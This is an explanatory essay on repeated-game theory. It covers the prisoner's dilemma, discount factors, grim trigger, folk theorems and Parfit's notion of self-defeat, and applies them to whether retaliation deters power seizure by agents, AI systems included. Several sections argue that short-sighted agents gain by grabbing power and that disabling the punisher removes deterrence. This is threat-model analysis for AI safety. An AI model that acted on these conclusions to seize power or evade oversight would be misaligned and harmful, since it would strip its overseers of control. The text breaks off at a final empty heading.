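# Whether seizing power is self-defeating for short-sighted agents: punishment and time horizons in repeated games

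## Repeated games and the claim that seizing power defeats itself

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, one of its basic models, the same parties face the same choice over and over, and can remember and respond to what happened before. Economists, political scientists and biologists use repeated games to explain why parties with conflicting interests often cooperate when no authority forces them to. The usual explanation is that a party that takes advantage of another now will get less cooperation from it later.

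The same reasoning supports the reassuring claim that seizing power defeats itself, because the agent that does it, whether a general, a company or an AI system, provokes retaliation or wrecks something it needs. Retaliation is the more familiar problem, but a grab can also backfire when nobody retaliates. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. A wolf that ate the young baboons might find fewer rodents even if no baboon fought back. The essay also points out that humans could wipe out bees but would lose the pollination.

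Instrumental convergence, the better-known thesis in AI safety, holds instead that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates its claim that power would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goals from its claim that agents are likely to pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So scruples can keep an agent from seeking power it would find useful. Fear of punishment can do the same, and is more interesting here because it could restrain even an agent with no scruples.

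Whether later punishment makes seizing power self-defeating depends on whose weighting of the future one uses. Suppose a general seizes the treasury, lives splendidly for a year and spends the next twenty in prison. An onlooker who counts every year equally will call the coup a disaster, but if the general cares only about the coming year, the coup did what he wanted. His imprisonment alone doesn't show that the coup was self-defeating in its own terms, a notion the philosopher Derek Parfit carefully defined. One would have to show that it served the general's own aims worse than something else he could have done.

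### A single round

The usual model of a power grab is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. The payoffs below are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the other side's second.

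| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

To cooperate is to keep to some arrangement, such as sharing office or honouring a contract. To defect against a side that is still cooperating is to grab. Each payoff has a conventional letter:

- T = 5, the temptation, for grabbing while the other side cooperates
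- R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation
- P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection
- S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating while the other side grabs

Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Axelrod also requires R to exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the two sides cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

In one isolated round, if the other side cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other side defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other side does. The same reasoning applies to the other side, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

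Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, that humans and advanced AI systems are heading into this position. Under present law, they argue, each side's best strategy would be to disempower or destroy the other permanently, however damaging the conflict. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that the two sides can play a long series of small rounds, trading to their mutual benefit, instead of one large round.

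### Repetition and the discount factor

Repetition may not lead to cooperation if both sides know when the game will end. Suppose both are rational, are certain of each other's rationality, and know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in round ten can affect a later round, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. But it relies on certainty about the other side's rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slight doubt about whether the other side will always defect can make it rational to cooperate until near the end. And if the game has the same chance of continuing after every round, there is no last round for the argument to start from.

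With no fixed last round, the agent has to compare a gain now with a long run of losses later. It does this using a discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 that is the weight it gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff n rounds away has weight δⁿ.

Take an agent with δ = 0.5 that receives 3 in every round for ever. Its total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6.

The total of 6 can be found with a short equation. If V is the total, the payoffs after the first 3 are worth 0.5V today, because they form the same endless stream starting one round later. So V = 3 + 0.5V, which gives V = 6. In general, a payoff of x in every round is worth x/(1 − δ). The same stream of 3s is worth 30 to an agent with δ = 0.9, and only 3 to an agent with δ = 0, which gives no weight to future rounds. The tenth round contributes about 1.2 points to the total at δ = 0.9 and about 0.006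 at δ = 0.5.

A discount factor of 0.5 can describe two different situations. The agent may care half as much about the next round as about this one. Or it may care about both equally, while the game has an even chance of ending after each round. It can then expect two rounds on average, so at 3 per round its expected total is again 6. If the agent cares less about the next round and the game might also end, its effective discount factor is the weight it gives the next round multiplied by the probability that the game continues. Saklakov (2026) uses this calculation in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* for an AI system that humans might shut down. If the system weights the next step at 0.99 and has a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

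The two readings have different implications for whether seizing power is self-defeating. The chance that the game will end is a fact about the world, so an agent can be wrong about it, and even a perfectly patient onlooker would have to allow for it. How much the agent cares about later payoffs is part of its aims, so caring little about them is not a mistake.

δ also depends on how long a round lasts. Axelrod considers players who regard a payoff two years away as worth half as much as one today. If they meet every two years, δ is 0.5. If they meet every month, it is about 0.97, even though their preferences haven't changed. The same agent can therefore be short-sighted when the other side needs years to respond and quite patient when the response comes within weeks.

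The phrase "shadow of the future", meaning the influence of expected later rounds on present choices, comes from Axelrod's work. He wrote in his 1984 book that the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present", and he began its chapter of advice to reformers by telling them to enlarge that shadow. Axelrod (1992) used the phrase again in *Citation Classic Commentary* to sum up the book and the article that preceded it. The idea is older. John Nash commented on a draft of Flood's report in the early 1950s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his comments already contained most of the apparatus: the difference between a known and an unknown last round, the equivalence of the two readings of the discount factor, and the strategy now called grim trigger.

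### Grim trigger, and whether anyone would pull it

A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history of play. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until either side defects, and then defects forever.

Against this plan an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. An agent that grabs gets 5 once, and after that the best it can do is to defect as well and collect 1 per round. Axelrod works out totals for two discount factors. (His opponent plays tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, but an agent that always defects earns the same against either plan.)

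| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Grab, then defect for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows have the same payoffs and punishment. They differ only in the weight on later rounds, and that difference reverses the answer. The required patience is the lowest discount factor at which the punishment makes a grab not worth it to the agent, and it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9.

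Grim trigger is the right strategy for testing whether seizing power is self-defeating, because no punishment is harsher. An agent can always secure at least 1 per round by defecting, so nobody can hold it below that level, and grim trigger holds it there forever. If this threat does not make steady cooperation worthwhile, no milder threat will. Grim trigger is still poor practical advice. Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the repeated game, judged permanent retaliation "too harsh for its own good" because it gives up on opponents that would have backed off after a milder response.

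A threat restrains an agent only if the agent believes it. Two plans can form a Nash equilibrium even though one contains a threat that its owner would rather not carry out, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Game theorists rule out such bluffs with a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the plans to be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if both sides follow their plans. For a power grab, this means asking whether the victim would still want to punish after the grab has happened.

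Grim trigger passes this test. After a grab both sides plan to defect for ever, and defecting is the best reply to a side that will defect regardless. Two players of tit for tat do not pass, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Suppose δ = 0.9 and one side has just grabbed. If the victim retaliates as tit for tat requires, the two sides take turns exploiting each other, and the victim's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, starting with 5, which is worth 26.3. If the victim cooperates instead, both sides return to 3 in every round, which is worth 30. The victim does better by forgiving, so an agent that can work this out has little reason to fear retaliation.

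This difficulty does not arise when the loss comes from dependence rather than punishment. The wolf loses the rodents from its diet whether or not anyone decides to punish it, so no threat has to be credible.

Retaliation also requires someone who is still able to retaliate. Axelrod states that in his game no player can eliminate the other or leave. A seizure of power may be an attempt to eliminate the other player, and if it succeeds, the later rounds never take place. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the same point about repetition in general, noting that a nuclear war "is fought only once". The table above therefore applies only to seizures that leave the victim able to respond.

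### Failing to see the future and not caring about it

People call an agent "short-sighted" either because it cannot foresee the later rounds or because it foresees them but gives them no weight. Both kinds of agent seize power, and they can look identical from outside, but only the first is making a mistake.

Suppose the first agent has a discount factor of δ = 0.9 but doesn't know that the other side will remember what it does. Offered a choice between 5 and 3, it takes the 5. At its own discount factor, it has given up a stream of payoffs worth 30 for one worth 14. This agent would benefit from having grim trigger explained to it, and would then change its behaviour.

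The second agent is fully myopic, with δ = 0. It may be able to predict every round of retaliation in detail, but it gives future payoffs zero weight and compares only 5 with 3. Explaining the punishment to an agent that already foresees it would not change its choice. By its own calculation at the moment of choice, it gains 2 points.

A more intelligent agent may be better at predicting punishment, but it will not necessarily hold back, because it may not care about consequences that far ahead. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith distinguishes the agency an AI system would need before it could rationally seek to take over from the motivations it would need. He places an "adequate temporal horizon" under motivations because it concerns how far ahead consequences matter to the system. A system could forecast decades ahead while its objective covered only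 what happens today.

Restraint also doesn't require foresight. Axelrod observes that bacteria have no brains but respond to what neighbouring organisms do, and can inherit these conditional responses. Selection over many generations can produce an organism that behaves as if it feared retaliation, although it foresees nothing. Predicting whether an agent will seize power may therefore require knowing what shaped its behaviour as well as what it can foresee. Whether the seizure failed on the agent's own terms depends on which outcomes its objective includes.

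## How much an agent must value the future before punishment restrains it

The required patience, δ*, depends on the payoffs, how long the punishment lasts, and how soon it starts.

### The required patience under grim trigger

An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). An agent that grabs at the start gets T once and P in every round after that. The stream of Ps would be worth P/(1 − δ) if it began now. It begins one round later, so it is worth δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as grabbing when

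R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Collecting the terms in δ turns this into δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so the required patience is

δ* = (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Grab, then defect for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Equivalently, the agent gains 2 points now by grabbing (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). All the later rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ), which is 0.25 at δ = 0.2 and 9 at δ = 0.9. An endless punishment therefore takes only half a point from an agent with δ = 0.2, but 18 points from one with δ = 0.9.

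If seizing power in round one wouldn't benefit the agent, waiting until round ten to do it wouldn't either, provided nobody has defected by then. The agent would face the same payoffs ahead as in round one and give them the same relative weights.

The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula because an agent that is alone in breaking the arrangement never receives it, as Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*. The other three payoffs determine the required patience. In Rasmusen's example, T is 8, R is 7 and P is 0, so a grab gains the agent one point once and loses it 7 points in every later round. The required patience is therefore only 0.125.

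The larger the prize T for seizing power, the more an agent must value the future before punishment restrains it. If T rises from 5 to 21 and nothing else changes, δ* rises to 0.9. If T is 101, δ* is 0.98. (With prizes that large, two patient sides would do even better by taking turns to grab, but the test for steady cooperation is the same.) The threshold also depends on what the agent expects after the grab. With T at 5, if it expected 2.9 per round afterwards instead of 1, δ* would be about 0.95. If it expected at least 3, as it might if the grab disabled the punisher, no amount of patience would restrain it.

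In the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (2006) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma that also has a threshold of 0.5. He notes that this corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per round, and concludes that only extremely impatient players would find defection tempting. That is reassuring if a round lasts a year. But if the other side needs ten years to respond, even an agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year gives the next round a weight of only 0.39, which is below the threshold, so it seizes power.

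### Punishments that end

Suppose both sides defect for n rounds after a grab and then return to cooperation. The agent still gains 2 points at once, but it now loses 2 points in only n later rounds. The threat restrains it when

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

For other payoffs, the 1 on the right becomes (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from a grab divided by the loss in each round of punishment.

| Rounds of punishment | Required patience |
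|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| for ever | 0.5 |

A single round of punishment fails to deter any agent that discounts the future at all, because the agent gains 2 points now and loses 2 points later. Two rounds are enough to deter a fairly patient agent, and extending the punishment beyond five rounds adds almost no deterrence. These threats are credible for the same reason as grim trigger. Grabbing again each time cooperation resumes doesn't help the agent, because if the punishment outweighs the gain from one grab, it also outweighs the gain from each repetition.

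A longer punishment cannot make up for an agent's impatience. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) write in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that with discounting, "arbitrarily long punishments are not arbitrarily severe". To restrain an agent with δ = 0.2, the other side would have to take 8 points from it in every later round rather than 2, leaving it with −5 per round. That is impossible in this game because the agent can always get at least 1 point by defecting.

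### Slow and unreliable detection

So far the other side has responded in the very next round. An official who skims from the treasury may go unnoticed for years. Suppose a grab pays 5 in each of k rounds before anyone notices, and 1 in every round after that. The k good rounds are worth 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and the bad ones are worth δᵏ/(1 − δ). Comparing the sum with 3/(1 − δ) gives the condition δᵏ ≥ 0.5, so

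δ* = 0.5^(1/k).

With k = 1 this is the familiar 0.5. It rises to about 0.71 for two rounds, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten.

The condition can also be stated without counting rounds. For punishment to restrain it, an agent must value a payoff at the time punishment would start at least half as much as the same payoff today. Axelrod's player, who values a payoff two years away half as much as one today, will hold back if punishment would begin within two years. An agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year will hold back if it would begin within about seven years. Faster auditing can therefore restrain an agent even if nobody can change its preferences.

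A third party can make slow detection less damaging. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, analyses a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, and a defector gets 2 if one of the others also defects. If all players see each other's choices immediately, the required patience is 1/3. If two players learn of each other's choices one round late, while the third sees both immediately, the required patience for those two rises to 0.414.

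Longer delays raise δ* further, but never above 0.5, as long as at least one other player sees each player's moves immediately. The first witness responds by defecting, which alone cuts the offender's payoff from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it gave up. Without such a witness, as in the two-sided case above, δ* rises towards 1 as the delay grows.

Kinateder proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain the same range of outcomes under any fixed, finite lag as they could without one. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the result to lags of random length, including cases where some news never arrives. For less patient players, small differences can have large effects. In slides titled *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes work with Catherine Moon on agents who learn of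 defections through a social network. Their experiments on random networks showed an abrupt switch between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting.

Detection can also be mistaken. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lectures, describes two partners who each choose whether to work or shirk. Both get 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk, and a partner who shirks alone gets 3. Neither sees what the other does. They see only whether the joint result is good or bad, and bad results sometimes happen when both have worked. Let p be the chance of a good result when both work, and q the chance when one of them shirks. If both partners shirk for ever after the first bad result, the threat keeps them working when

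δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1.

If results reveal shirking perfectly (p = 1, q = 0), the required discount factor is 1/3, as in the earlier formula. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it rises to about 0.59. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.85, shirking barely affects the results, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

Noise also leads the partners to punish each other when neither has shirked. With p = 0.9, they can expect their first bad result after about ten rounds, and cooperation then ends for good. Wolitzky's remedy is to punish a bad result only with the probability needed to keep both partners working. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, each partner then averages 1.75 per round instead of 2, and more patience does not raise that average. The partners could avoid this loss if separate signals showed who had probably shirked, because the suspect could then compensate the other instead of both losing.

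### An agent that stops counting at a cut-off

A discount factor describes concern that fades gradually. Concern can also stop abruptly. Suppose an agent gives full weight to H rounds, including the present one, and no weight to anything later. If it expects to go on cooperating, cooperation is worth HR to it. A grab now is worth T + (H − 1)P. It refrains when

HR ≥ T + (H − 1)P,

which with the usual payoffs is 3H ≥ H + 4, or H ≥ 2. At H = 2 the agent is indifferent, with 6 points either way. At H = 3 cooperation wins by 9 to 7. Looking one or two rounds past the present is therefore enough, provided those rounds count fully. This is the same requirement as before in a different form: the rounds of punishment must together weigh at least as much as the round in which the agent grabs.

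But the agent may not expect to go on cooperating. Suppose a minister will leave office after ten rounds and cares about nothing beyond that date. Against grim trigger, grabbing at once earns him 14 points and cooperating throughout earns 30. His best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and grab in the tenth, which earns 32. The punishment would come only after he leaves office, so the threat delays his grab but doesn't prevent it. If the other side also ignores everything after that date, both are in effect playing a game with a known last round, and by backward induction they defect from the start.

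The outcome changes if the cut-off moves forward with the agent, so that it always counts the present round and the next H − 1. With H = 3, its best plan is to cooperate twice and then grab, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points. But two rounds later, the round it chose for the grab is the first of a new three-round window, and waiting again looks better than grabbing, so the agent can postpone the grab forever. If it instead expects the arrangement to collapse next round whatever it does, it compares 5 + 1 + 1 with 3 + 1 + 1 and grabs immediately. Predicting its choice therefore requires knowing both H and what it expects itself and others to do later.

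A random ending does not trigger backward induction as a fixed one does, but according to Rasmusen's 1992 paper, the chance of ending has to stay low. If it rises towards certainty, as a person's risk of death does with age, the usual results for patient players no longer apply, even if it never reaches certainty.

Cooperation does not always unravel in games with a known last round. *Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) describes a two-round game with two stable endings, one worth 4 to each player and the other worth 1. In the first round, each player gets 5 by cooperating or 6 by grabbing. If the players agree to finish on the good ending after cooperation and the bad one after a grab, cooperating is worth 5 + 4δ and grabbing is worth 6 + δ, where δ is the discount factor. A discount factor of only 1/3 is then enough to sustain cooperation in the first round. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only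 one stable ending, mutual defection, so the players cannot punish a first-round grab by switching to a worse one.

### What patient players can sustain

The calculations above cover particular threats, while the folk theorems describe what sufficiently patient players could sustain if they could use any threat. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

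These theorems use the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold an agent who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, which an agent can always secure by defecting.

The theorems are about average payoffs per round. A combination of these payoffs is feasible if it can be produced by mixing outcomes of the stage game (the single interaction that the players repeat). It is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call it obvious that an equilibrium must meet both conditions, since no one would accept less than they could secure alone. Patient players need surprisingly little else to sustain such payoffs in equilibrium.

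In the classical version, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff can be sustained in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, everyone follows a plan that produces those payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. The player who departs gains in one round but loses in every later round, and the losses outweigh the gain when the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

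The weakness is that punishing someone may hurt the punishers, who would then rather not do it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) avoids this problem by having the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after any departure. Each player is then doing the best it can given what the others do, so the threat is credible. This method works for every feasible combination of payoffs that all the players prefer to some equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, that means every feasible combination that gives both players more than 1.

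In other games the minmax payoff can be well below anything the players get in a one-round equilibrium, and Friedman's method cannot be used to threaten them with it. Fudenberg and Maskin closed most of this gap. For two players, they proved that every feasible combination of payoffs above the minmax can be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. After a departure, each player holds the other to the minmax for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. The punishment has to last long enough to wipe out the gain from the offence, but be short enough that sitting through it and returning to the plan is better than refusing to take part.

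With three or more players, punishing one of them can require a sacrifice from the others. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore give the punishers a small permanent reward once the punishment is over. This requires an extra condition, full dimensionality, which in effect means that players can be rewarded separately. They show why the condition is needed with a game in which three players each pick one of two options. Everyone gets 1 if all three pick the same option, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, but they then get 0 too. Because all three always get the same payoff, the punishers can't be rewarded separately from the player they punished, and no equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

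"Sufficiently patient" means something different for each arrangement. With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, and permanent mutual defection as the punishment, the thresholds are:

| Arrangement | Required patience of both sides |
|---|---|
| Both defect in every round | 0 |
| The two sides take turns grabbing | 0.25 |
| Both cooperate in every round | 0.5 |
| One side always cooperates, and the other grabs every second round | 0.84 |

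The threshold for taking turns depends on the agent whose turn it is to be exploited. That agent gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). If it defected, it would get 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ). Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), taking turns is sustainable when 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 0.25. Two agents with discount factors of 0.3 could therefore do better than permanent defection by taking turns, even though they could not sustain steady cooperation.

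The last row shows that greater patience can sustain exploitation as well as steady cooperation. The side that always cooperates gets 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, or about 1.5 on average, while the other side averages about 4. The cooperating side is most tempted to defect in the rounds when it is due to get 3 and could take 5. It keeps cooperating if 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which requires δ to be at least 0.84. A side that patient will put up with regular exploitation because permanent conflict would be worse.

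### The harshest credible punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection already holds the offender to its minmax payoff, so no other punishment can lower δ* below 0.5. In other games, a better-designed punishment can restrain less patient agents. Ray gives an example from the economist Dilip Abreu in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output. If both choose low, each earns 10, but a firm that secretly switches to medium earns 15 in that round. If both choose medium, which is an equilibrium of the single round, each earns 7. If both choose high, each loses 15. A firm whose rival chooses high can avoid a loss by choosing low, so the minmax payoff is 0.

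| What follows a switch to medium output | Required patience |
|---|---|
| Both produce at the medium level for ever | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| Both produce at the high level for one round, then return to low | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| The rival produces at the high level for ever, and the offender earns 0 | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 |

The one-round price war seems to need the offender's cooperation, since the offender must also produce at the high level and lose 15. The offender cooperates because refusing would restart the punishment, while accepting the loss restores the profit of 10 per round. The loss and the discounted later profits add up to at least 0 when δ is 0.6 or more.

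The permanent punishment requires a discount factor of at least 8/15 because the punisher must be patient enough to carry it out. The punisher earns 7 per round by flooding the market but could earn 15 by cutting back to medium. It keeps punishing only because, if it stops, the two firms swap roles and it becomes the one that earns 0. A firm that knew it would earn 0 forever after cheating would not cheat at any discount factor from 1/3 up. An agent can therefore be patient enough to be deterred by a punishment that its victim is too impatient to carry out.

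*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proved that this approach works in general. Each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and moving to it is the harshest punishment that others can credibly threaten against that player. Players can sustain any sustainable outcome by threatening each player with this same punishment for every offence, large or small. If the offender resists, the others start the punishment again.

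Even Abreu's punishments cannot push an agent below its minmax payoff, m. So under any punishment, an agent needs patience of at least (T − R)/(T − m) to stay at R. For the firms, this minimum is 1/3.

### Patience leaves many outcomes open

The folk theorems show that patient players can sustain cooperation, but such players won't necessarily cooperate. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor. Modica (2025) gives a short proof for repeated games in general. If the other players will play their parts of a one-round equilibrium forever, whatever anyone does today, then a player's choice today has no effect on the others' future play, so the best reply is to play the same equilibrium. Two agents with δ = 0.99 who each expect the other to defect will both defect, even though steady cooperation would be worth three times as much to each.

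Rasmusen extended this in 1992 by proving that, under mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can produce any pattern of behaviour over a finite number of rounds and still be in equilibrium. In one of his examples, the two players in a prisoner's dilemma both defect once, then each exploits the other twice, and they cooperate from then on. Each keeps to this sequence because deviating would bring permanent defection. An observer who watched only the first five rounds would see at least one player defect in every round. Seeing a patient agent defect therefore doesn't show that deterrence has broken down. Nor can an observer tell from a long peace alone which threat, if any, has maintained it.

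Ray describes the result as a dilemma for the theory, which was meant to explain cooperation but ends up "explaining too much". Wolitzky notes that economists sometimes assume that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. He also says that cooperation requires patience, credible punishments, and enough information to connect later rewards and punishments to what players did.

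The theory therefore gives firmer predictions about impatient agents than about patient ones. In this prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation is not an equilibrium if both sides have a discount factor below 0.5, and it is one of many equilibria if both are above 0.5. Someone who argues that far-sighted agents will not seize power must also give a reason to expect them to settle on restraint, such as an established custom or a clear agreement about what counts as a violation.

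### Agents that count only the present

A fully myopic agent (δ = 0) counts only its payoff in the current round, so in equilibrium its action must be a best reply to the other side's action in that round. If both sides are fully myopic, they must play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides always defect.

Punishment also fails to restrain agents that care only a little about the future. An agent that cooperates in any round loses at least 1 point compared with defecting. Its future payoff is at best 5 points per round and at worst 1, so cooperating can earn it at most 4 extra points in each later round. At δ = 0.2, all later rounds together count for a quarter as much as the current one, so those extra points are worth at most 1 point now. The agent can't get even that much, because a side that gave it 5 in every round would get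 0 itself and would do better by defecting. So if both sides have a discount factor of 0.2 or less, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. Rasmusen illustrates the general point with an interest rate of 1,000 per cent, at which a payment next year is worth little more than one in a hundred years.

Impatient agents may still cooperate. The result is only that they play equilibria of the single round, and in some games cooperation is one of those. Suppose guards catch half of all treasury thieves on the spot, so that the average payoff from a grab falls from 5 to 2. The punishment now comes in the same round as the gain. If its partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by grabbing, so it will cooperate even if it has no interest in future rounds. If the partner defects, the agent still gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.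 What the agent does depends on what it expects its partner to do.

In a game from Rasmusen's 1992 paper, every player names a number between 0 and 1. If they all name the same number, each receives that amount. Otherwise they all receive nothing. A fully myopic player will name 0.8 if it expects everyone else to name 0.8, and 0.3 if it expects 0.3, although everyone would be better off with 0.8. The player is equally impatient in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what it expects the others to do.

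The result for δ = 0 also assumes that agents judge an action by what it causes. Conitzer describes a person in a two-day lockdown who can't remember the day before or tell which day it is. Each morning he can eat a cookie that gives him 1 unit of happiness at once and takes away 3 the next day. He cares only about today, so if he considers only what his choice will cause, he eats the cookie. Under evidential decision theory, he instead asks how well off he should expect to be given that he chooses a particular action. Because both mornings look the same to him, eating the cookie now is evidence that he eats it on the other day too. If he thinks that he would make the same choice on both days, and that today is equally likely to be either, then eating means an even chance that he loses 3 units today because of yesterday's cookie. He should expect 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 from eating and 0 from abstaining,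 so he abstains even though he gives tomorrow no weight.

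## Whether a grab defeats the agent's own aims or someone else's

Philosophers use "self-defeating" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it often describes any plan that ends badly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory about what people should do self-defeating if the aims it gives them are achieved less well when they follow it. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. A neighbour's life isn't part of that aim, so the theory isn't self-defeating just because following it ruins the neighbour's life.

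Parfit distinguishes direct from indirect self-defeat, and individual from collective self-defeat. Adams (1989) summarizes direct self-defeat as the result of actually doing what a theory recommends, and indirect self-defeat as the result of trying to follow the theory or of having the desires or dispositions that go with it.

| | One person | A whole group |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Someone succeeds in following the theory, and so achieves their own aims worse than if they had not | All succeed in following it, and each one's aims are worse achieved than if none had |
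| **Indirect** | Someone tries to follow the theory, and their aims suffer | All try to follow it, and their aims suffer |

Indirect self-defeat can come from incompetence. Parfit imagines stealing whenever he believes he won't be caught, and often being caught. He sets such cases aside because the fault lies in the thief and not in the theory. He is more interested in people who never miscalculate but lose because of the kind of people they are. In his example, a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. But the man never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. The driver can tell that he won't pay once he is home, and leaves him in the desert.

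An agent with a reputation for grabbing can lose in the same way. Suppose the other side can see that the agent's δ is 0.2, and cooperates only with agents it expects to cooperate. Both defect from the start, and the agent gets 1 per round, worth 1.25 to it. If the agent had been trustworthy and the other side had known this, it could have had 3 per round, worth 3.75. It loses 2 points in the first round alone, so even a very short-sighted agent can regret its reputation. But it never got the chance to grab, so this loss doesn't show that grabbing would have been a mistake.

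### Whose payoffs and whose discount factor

Parfit's definitions of "self-defeating" apply to theories, but they can be adapted to a single act. A grab is self-defeating in its own terms if the agent could have done better by acting differently, judged by the agent's own payoffs, weighted by the agent's own discount factor. An evaluation that uses someone else's payoffs or discount factor applies an outside standard.

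Take an agent with δ = 0.2 whose partner plays grim trigger. If the agent grabs, it gets 5, 1, 1, … and its partner gets 0, 1, 1, …. If it cooperates, both get 3, 3, 3, ….

| Payoffs counted | Discount factor | Grab | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 0.2 | 5.25 | 3.75 |
| The agent's | 0.9 | 14 | 30 |
| Both sides' | 0.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Both sides' | 0.9 | 23 | 60 |

Only the top row uses the agent's own standard, and by that standard the grab succeeds. A patient onlooker correctly calculates that, at his own discount factor, the agent gives up a stream of payoffs worth 30 for one worth 14. Someone who shares the agent's impatience can also condemn the grab by counting the victim's losses. That objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to get what it wanted.

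A grab can also look better by someone else's standards than by the agent's own. If the agent has δ = 0.9 and an impatient supporter has δ = 0.2, the supporter can approve of a grab that badly damages the agent's own aims.

The test also depends on what the agent could have done instead. If its partner was going to defect from the second round onwards regardless, steady cooperation was never available. The agent could only choose between grabbing, which yields 5, 1, 1, …, and cooperating in the first round, which yields 3, 1, 1, …. At δ = 0.9 these are worth 14 and 12, so even a patient agent does better by grabbing.

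### Miscalculation and indifference

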